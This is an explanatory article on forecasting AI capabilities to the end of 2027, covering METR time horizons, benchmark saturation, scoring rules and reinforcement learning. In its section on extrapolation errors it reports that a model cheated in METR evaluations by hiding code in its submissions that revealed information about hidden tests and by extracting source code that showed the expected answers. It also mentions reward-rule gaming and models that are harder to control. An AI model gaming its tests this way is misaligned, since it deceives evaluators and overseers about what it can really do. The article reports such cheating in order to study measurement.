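# Forecasting AI capabilities to the end of 2027: likely gains and likely remaining limits

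## What a forecast of AI capability for the end of 2027 must specify

Forecasting AI capability means saying what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date, and how probable that is. Forecasters work from trends in test scores, records of AI at work, surveys of experts and their own judgement, and at the end of 2026 they disagree widely about a date only a year off. In November the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes dated forecasts, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The same month the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show systems far weaker than such forecasts imply. Much of that disagreement is about evidence, but some of it arises because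 people use the same words to forecast different things, which is easier to fix.

A forecast must specify its exact deadline, because "by 2027" can mean the start or the end of the year. Someone who says "by 2027" in December 2026 most naturally means by 31 December 2027, about thirteen months away, and the phrase has that meaning from here on. "Before 2028" means the same. Some older forecasts used the start of the year instead. For example, the prediction-market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* had "by 2026" in its title and a deadline of 1 January 2026 in its rules. Other forecasts give a deadline partway through the year. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a claim that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined in *What's up with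 Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Powerful AI could miss that deadline and still arrive by the end of 2027.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns patterns. This stage is called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, explains that if the scoring rule doesn't capture what the researchers wanted, a model can do well in tests without behaving as they intended.

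On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools through software called a harness. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The model writes a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the text the model is continuing. The model then writes an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the program's tests and feeds back any errors. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished. The tools can be anything the harness can operate, such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a booking system. Any test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a better harness may improve the result with no change in the model.

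A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to above 80% within a year. But the grading rule can be wrong. In a simulated airline help desk, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the rule counted this as a failure. When a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers first suspect that the task is faulty.

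### Once, reliably, affordably, in use

"AI can do expense reports" might mean that a system has produced a correct one once, that it produces them reliably, that it does so at an acceptable cost, or that people use it for the job. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains of a similar confusion among forecasters, because some mean the date when a capability exists and others mean the date when it changes something in the physical world.

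Some tasks, such as finding a proof, need only one success, unlike payroll, which has to be right every month. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of a research version of Claude. It also reports that the communities around the proof-checking software Lean said they had formally verified the proof.

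A forecast of success over repeated attempts must specify whether it uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets at least one of three attempts right with probability 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and all three with probability 0.75³, about 42%. Over ten attempts, the probabilities are nearly 100% and about 6%.

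That arithmetic treats every attempt as an independent draw at the same odds, which is often false. Two agents could both score 75% on a benchmark, one by always succeeding on three quarters of the tasks and always failing the rest, the other by succeeding three times in four on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents with a consistency score, which averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.25. An employer could get a lot of use out of the first agent by learning which quarter of the work not to give it.

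Cost is easier to state. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, at $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. An agent that writes two million tokens on a job therefore costs $80, plus the price of what it reads and the time of whoever checks the result. That is cheap for a week of engineering work but far too much to spend on an expense report.

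How much people use AI is a separate question from what it can do. A firm might avoid using a capable system because of the law, habit or the work of checking its output, and even heavy use may bring only modest gains. In late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, according to Redwood Research, but the staff estimated that it sped up their own work by 20 to 40%.

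### Whose model counts

AI companies restrict access to some models and keep others entirely internal. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic limits access mainly to organisations that pass its checks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's summary of the article, the two companies' unreleased models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, are harder to control, and may in some cases never be released to the public.

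A statement about what "AI" can do at the end of 2027 could be true only of models inside one company, and it could be very hard to check. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A forecast that covers internal models needs a named judge who will have access to them.

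### Making a forecast gradeable

A forecaster who wants a clear verdict has to fix seven things in advance:

- the task
- the success rate
- how much human help the system may have
- what it may cost
- the date
- whether unreleased models count
- who decides

A forecast should also state its probability and any conditions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which it grades simply as "false". It grades Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any single human as "mostly false" and notes that uneven abilities make the prediction difficult to evaluate.

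The best template is probably the bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They named ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* suggests limiting each task to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, allows "little or no human involvement" in the books, screenplays and discoveries, excludes physical tasks, and leaves the decision to a panel that both sides accept. The bet is about what is technically feasible, so a task does not count as failed merely because nobody expected it to be profitable.

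Even so, the bettors had to revise one task, which originally required a system to convert "arbitrary" published proofs into a form that software can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, they agreed that the system must convert proofs from 20 papers in different fields and get all 20 right. The proofs may rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries or that take only a little more reading to reach from those.

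A single success rate can also hide the errors that matter. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja forecasts a 40% chance of an AI that can police the touch-move rule in chess, under which players must move any piece they touch. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give a reasonable justification for its decision in more than 90% of ambiguous cases.

A forecast must specify how much human help the AI can get, which is the item forecasters most easily forget and graders find hardest to observe. *hurtling through 2026* discusses its author's earlier prediction that AI would make a passable visual novel, a simple story game, from a one-paragraph prompt. Several games on sale are advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the author bets that most of them took far more human work than writing one paragraph.

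Some milestones are defined by a hypothetical choice. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, defines its Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company will face exactly that choice, so whoever judges whether the milestone has been reached has to estimate what the company would prefer.

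With all this in hand, take the claim "AI will do office work by 2027". Read loosely, it came true when chatbots began to draft emails. Read strictly, it is close to the 35 to 65% forecast from Lifland and colleagues, which concerns systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. A gradeable version in between might run:

> On 31 December 2027, at least one AI agent that any business can buy will complete at least 80% of 200 office assignments in bookkeeping, customer service and administration. An independent evaluator draws the assignments at random from the past year's records of twenty firms. Each assignment takes a trained employee two to eight hours at a computer. The agent gets the same brief and files as the employee, and no help after that. It costs less per assignment than the employee's wage for those hours. An assignment counts as complete if a majority of three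 practitioners, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work, decide that the firm could use the result as it stands. The probability of this outcome is 40%.

The 40% is only a placeholder. The forecast covers capability, average success rate and cost, but not use, so it could come true even if no firm had adopted the agent. To test reliability as well, the evaluator would run each assignment five times and count only those the agent completes successfully all five times. The same judges should also assess employees' work, since it would not pass every time either.

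A precise measure may miss what matters. The AI Futures Project used one survey to track how much the public cares about AI, and the survey showed no change over a year in which the forecasters thought interest had plainly grown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They also admitted that they had not made clear whether their dates described the world as they expected it to go or a world that develops AI as fast as is technically feasible, and chose the latter. This condition matters because a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can't be tested if one happens, and Exame reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work for safety reasons.

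A forecast must give a probability as well as a year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches humans generally, but their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. Forecasts can also vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives August 2026 medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, who also saw a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

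### Brittleness, grounding and calibration

Brittleness is one of three weaknesses that often come up in arguments about what AI will still get wrong in 2027. An agent is brittle if it fails after a change that would not trouble a competent person. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". They divide accuracy after such a change by accuracy before it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75.

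Grounding is the connection of a system's words and actions to the physical world and to the facts of the situation. A cooking assistant lacks grounding if it tells someone to put a 50-centimetre tray in a 45-centimetre oven. A travel agent program lacks it if its last message is "Your flight has been booked" but the airline's database holds no reservation. For this reason, Anthropic has its graders check the database.

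Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days to which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to an agent that attaches 80% confidence to its answers, and to people who make forecasts about agents. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which days were more likely to be rainy.

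### Scoring a probability

The Brier score penalises poor calibration and also this kind of unhelpfulness. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so in their tables higher is better.) Take two invented forecasters and three events:

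| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | did not happen | 60% | 0.3600 | 90% | 0.8100 |
| C | happened | 60% | 0.1600 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.203 | | 0.272 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on two events and the wrong way on one. The bold forecaster scored worse than someone who answered 50% throughout, entirely because of event B, which did not happen. If B had happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.005 and the cautious one 0.137. Three events are far too few to show which forecaster is better.

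Exaggerating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. This score is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

McLau's 60% on the Millennium problem scores 0.36. On the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, which will score about 0.03 if he loses and 0.69 if he wins. Brundage bet $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Treated as a forecast, that 91% would score 0.83 if he loses and 0.01 if he wins.

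## Test-score trends and their extension to the end of 2027

Most people who forecast AI capabilities extend a trend in test scores, most often the growth of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On the latest figures, this horizon is about one working week. If it keeps growing at its recent pace, it will be about twelve working weeks at the end of 2027. How far to trust that projection depends on how METR calculates the horizon, because a single scoring choice can shift the result by more than a year's worth of progress.

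### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues at METR. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so the team measured every task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then looked at how a model's success rate falls as that time rises.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, that a program can score. The tasks take people from a few seconds to many hours. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review that shares the paper's title, gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, and it estimates the time for tasks nobody has done. Then the model attempts each task inside a harness, and METR records which attempts succeed.

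The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. To find the task length at which the model succeeds with some other probability p, one rearranges the formula:

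$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the choice of p matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two numbers imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.4. On that curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks, and it would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. A model with a five-hour horizon can therefore fail at some tasks that take a person much less than five hours and complete some that take much longer.

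METR also gives a confidence interval for each horizon. It randomly resamples the tasks, the families of related tasks and the model's runs many times, refits the curve each time, and reports how much the horizon varies. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR picked, but not for errors that affect all the tasks in the same way, such as overestimating how long every task takes humans.

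### Growth from minutes to a working week

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a revised measure, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1; METR, 2026), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new suite the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024.

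The first five rows of the table below come from that release. The Claude Opus 4.6 row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's November update, which used different tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
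| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | rounded press figure |

The intervals widen toward the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks the model solves and some it fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR must build much longer ones. Those are expensive, because getting one data point by timing three people on a forty-hour task takes three person-weeks of skilled labour.

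METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that those abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite, TH2, has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than earlier tasks. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgement, on which the models did much worse.

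The headline result was that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are rounded and second-hand, taken from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news outlet The Information. METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so the calculations below assume that the working week is a 50% horizon and count it as 40 hours.

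The figures are at least consistent with an extension of the TH1.1 trend. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. This is a rough check because the test suite changed.

METR has also checked how much its results depend on the software that runs the test. For TH1.1 it moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the old tasks in both. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while the one for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because of how it prompted them. Changing the software might move a model a few months along the trend, but these differences are too small to explain the growth in the table.

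### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly software, so a broader measure is also useful. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a single benchmark isn't enough because it can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time between those scores.

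Overlap between benchmarks solves this. Suppose one model scores 30% on an easy test and 0% on a hard one, a second scores 90% and 10%, and a third scores 100% and 60%. The easy test can't show how far the third model is ahead of the second, and the hard test can't show how far the first is behind. But the second model has an informative score on both, so it links the two tests into one scale. Epoch does this for many models and benchmarks at once by fitting another logistic curve:

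$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The scale is set by convention, like the Celsius scale, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100. A forecast depends on how fast the best score rises.

Epoch puts that rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both numbers appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

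Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting ECI points into time horizons, in which about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points, it would double every 3.7 months, which is close to the 3.6 months from METR's update.

The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw heavily on programming and other work that a computer can mark, and AI companies train their models on that kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several metrics around 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with answers that are harder to check.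 If so, both measures would overstate progress on other work, despite agreeing with each other.

### How fast a hard test can fall

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it was no longer useful for comparing strong models. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The rise took fourteen months, which is one month longer than the time left until the end of 2027.

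The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected errors in the problem set in June 2026 and cut it to 43 problems. Wrong answers in the key would have lowered earlier scores, so the correction may explain some of the rise, but it could hardly explain the whole jump from 5% to nearly 100%.

In Epoch's formula, the same gain in capability raises a score much more around 50% than near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who saw the 5% score in July 2025 and assumed steady gains of a few points a month would have been badly wrong by the following summer. A low score on a hard test today is therefore poor evidence that models will still fail it at the end of 2027, unless there is another reason to expect slow progress. Near-maximum scores on a mathematics test show that models can solve the kind of problem it contains, but not how much they can do with a problem that nobody has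 yet stated properly.

### Thirteen months of doubling

If a quantity doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}$$

The end of 2027 is thirteen months after the end of November 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that allows 3.6 doublings, or about twelvefold growth. The table applies this calculation to a starting horizon of one working week. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in April 2026. They had previously used 5.5 months, and shortened it partly because of the TH1.1 revision and partly because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued the faster trend that began in 2024.

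| Doubling time | Growth over 13 months | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | The same, counting from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12.2 times | 12 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 4 months | 9.5 times | 9.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 4.5 months | 7.4 times | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 7 months | 3.6 times | 3.6 weeks | 5 weeks |

The last column shows how the forecast changes with the starting date. METR plots each model at its release date, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, sixteen months before the end of 2027. Companies have released stronger models since. If the one-week horizon is dated to September, the trend line was already well above a week by the end of November, and the forecast almost doubles. The rest of this section starts from November, which is the more cautious choice.

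All of these are 50% horizons. Someone who wants to hand over work and rely on the result will care more about the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon is still about eleven times the 80% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, then twelve weeks at 50% corresponds to just over one week at 80%. Alternatively, Naam reports an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and doubling that every 3.6 months for 21 months gives almost six working weeks. An 80% horizon of one to six weeks would be a large increase from a few hours, but it is much shorter than the twelve weeks projected at 50%.

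Some forecasts also depend on a longer 80% horizon than the one to six weeks this trend gives for the end of 2027. In April, Kokotajlo thought that AI would reach his Automated Coder milestone at an 80% horizon of about one year, down from three years in his earlier estimate. A working year is about 50 weeks, so getting there would take another three to five and a half doublings. At 3.6 months each, those would end between late 2028 and the summer of 2029. If he still requires a year, steady doubling won't reach the milestone by November 2027, his median date as of August. That date would require either a lower threshold or doublings that get shorter as AI helps with its own development.

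### What could throw the extrapolation off

An error in the estimate of today's horizon produces a proportional error in the forecast. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were equally uncertain, the forecast of 12 weeks at the end of 2027 would become a range of 5 to 67 weeks, even if the growth rate were known exactly. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

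The shortage of very long tasks probably made estimates too low for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, counted 19 tasks in METR's data that would take people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model does that well on the hardest tasks available, its true horizon could be much longer than the estimate. The essay therefore argued that agents would succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and the reported result for GPT-6 Astra bears this out. TH2 should reduce the bias for now, but the bias will return if the horizon grows twelvefold, because METR would then need many tasks that take people several months, and it has thirteen months to make them.

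Human times are also uncertain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1 and estimated the rest. The true horizons are longer than reported if those estimates are too short, as people's estimates of project length often are, and shorter if the estimates are too long. The published intervals treat the times as correct, so they don't show which is the case. A constant error wouldn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. The second kind is more worrying because estimates are likely to be worse for month-long tasks than for day-long ones.

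Naam points out that METR's task times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist who knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes a capable newcomer twelve weeks could then take the specialist who would normally do it about six working days. An employer who reads the horizon as specialist time will overestimate how much work the AI can do.

Cheating by models is a larger problem. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

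When a model cheats on a run, METR can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these treatments give horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours respectively. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is over sixteen months of progress, which is longer than the forecast period. A trend through recent models is only meaningful if METR treats cheating the same way for each of them. Even then, a rise in cheating would make growth look slower if those runs count as failures and faster if they count as successes. METR adds that the wording of the prompts may affect how much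 a model cheats.

Some test items are faulty. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem benchmark that was already a cleaned-up version of an older one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited it again, examining 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that wrote a correct fix every time might score only about 84%. Forecasters who saw scores level off just above 80% could easily have mistaken the defects for a limit of the models.

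The same audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which can help them reproduce the particular fix that the tests accept. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, and the net effect depends on the benchmark. In September Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". METR's tasks have had similar faults. Those it changed or removed for TH1.1 included some with confusing descriptions, which understate a model's ability, and some that were easy to game, which overstate it.

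Changing the tasks can alter the estimated growth rate as well as the scores. When METR moved to TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over thirteen months, the old rate implies growth of about five times and the new one about eight. METR considers the new suite better, and it may well be, but this is a large difference for an update that was meant to be routine. TH2 changes the tasks again, so it could also change the estimated rate.

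Part of the measured growth in time horizons may also come from the scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. In that fit, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, though both are tenfold increases.

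In 2023 and 2024, models passed through a range of task lengths where longer tasks were not much harder, so a trend fitted to those years could exaggerate how fast they were improving and make a forecast too high. This objection is reasonable, but it has less force now because growth has been fast beyond that range too. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both past it, the time horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Fithian finds that the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular for the other lengths measured. Nobody yet knows whether it stays regular for tasks of several weeks, where most of the extrapolation takes place.

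METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make a task more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. Those models are now well over a year old, and messy tasks were harder from the start, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about systems in 2026. The objection still matters for interpreting a horizon. In October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, a length at which a model with a one-week horizon should succeed well over half the time. Forecasts of performance at work based on the METR trend are therefore likely to be too high.

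Apart from these measurement problems, the growth itself could slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the fast trend since 2024 to reinforcement learning. At first AI companies used only a small share of their computing power for it, so they could increase that share many times over without needing much more computing power in total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power does. The post predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in November, almost exactly a tenfold increase each year, suggests that it had not yet done so. If the doubling time went back to seven months in the middle of 2027, the 50% horizon would reach about seven weeks at the end of the year instead of twelve.

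A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on any one of these rates can instead calculate how slow growth would have to be for a given forecast to fail. For METR's 50% horizon to grow from one week to one working month by the end of 2027, it has to double at least every 6.2 months. Growth from 2023 onward was faster than that on both the old suite and TH1.1. If today's horizon is only half a week, the required doubling time drops to 4.2 months, about the TH1.1 rate since 2023, and the forecast's chance of being right is closer to even. A forecast of twelve weeks has no margin for error, because it requires the starting value to be right and the fastest of the four rates in the table to last another thirteen months.

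## Tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement

A program can score nearly all the tasks behind those trends. METR acknowledged early on, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". A forecast of a twelve-week horizon is therefore mainly about tasks whose results someone can verify quickly and by rule. Much paid work isn't like that. Lee notes that in real workplaces, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change partway through a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

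The difference matters for forecasting because AI companies can train models far more cheaply on checkable tasks than on judgement tasks, where only experts or later events can show how good the work is.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checking

In the kind of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains, the score comes from an automatic checker, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof-checking program. In each round of training, the model makes many attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the checker gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. A common way to turn these scores into an adjustment is to compare each attempt with the average for the same problem:

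$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score of all attempts at that problem, and Aᵢ is how hard training pushes towards that attempt (or away from it, if negative). Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Nobody has to write a correct solution or explain why the other twelve failed. If the successful attempts share a useful habit, such as trying a formula on a small case first, that habit becomes more common.

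The method needs both successes and failures. If all 16 attempts fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.01% the chance is 0.6%. A class of hard problems can therefore provide almost no training signal for a long time, then a lot once the model starts to solve a few of them. This may partly explain why scores on tests like FrontierMath Tier 4 can stay low and then rise quickly.

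*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. It describes striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% in under a year, largely without bigger training runs. But all the paper's examples of striking gains are tests with known answers, so they can't show how much slower progress was elsewhere.

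METR's data makes it hard to show that AI agents do better on tasks because the results can be checked. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 enter METR's task environments and rate the tasks on various properties, then compared the ratings with how hard each task was for AI systems. Simple, measurable properties did not describe well which tasks were hard. However, every task in the set has an automatic scorer, so the analysis couldn't compare checkable work with work that is harder to check.

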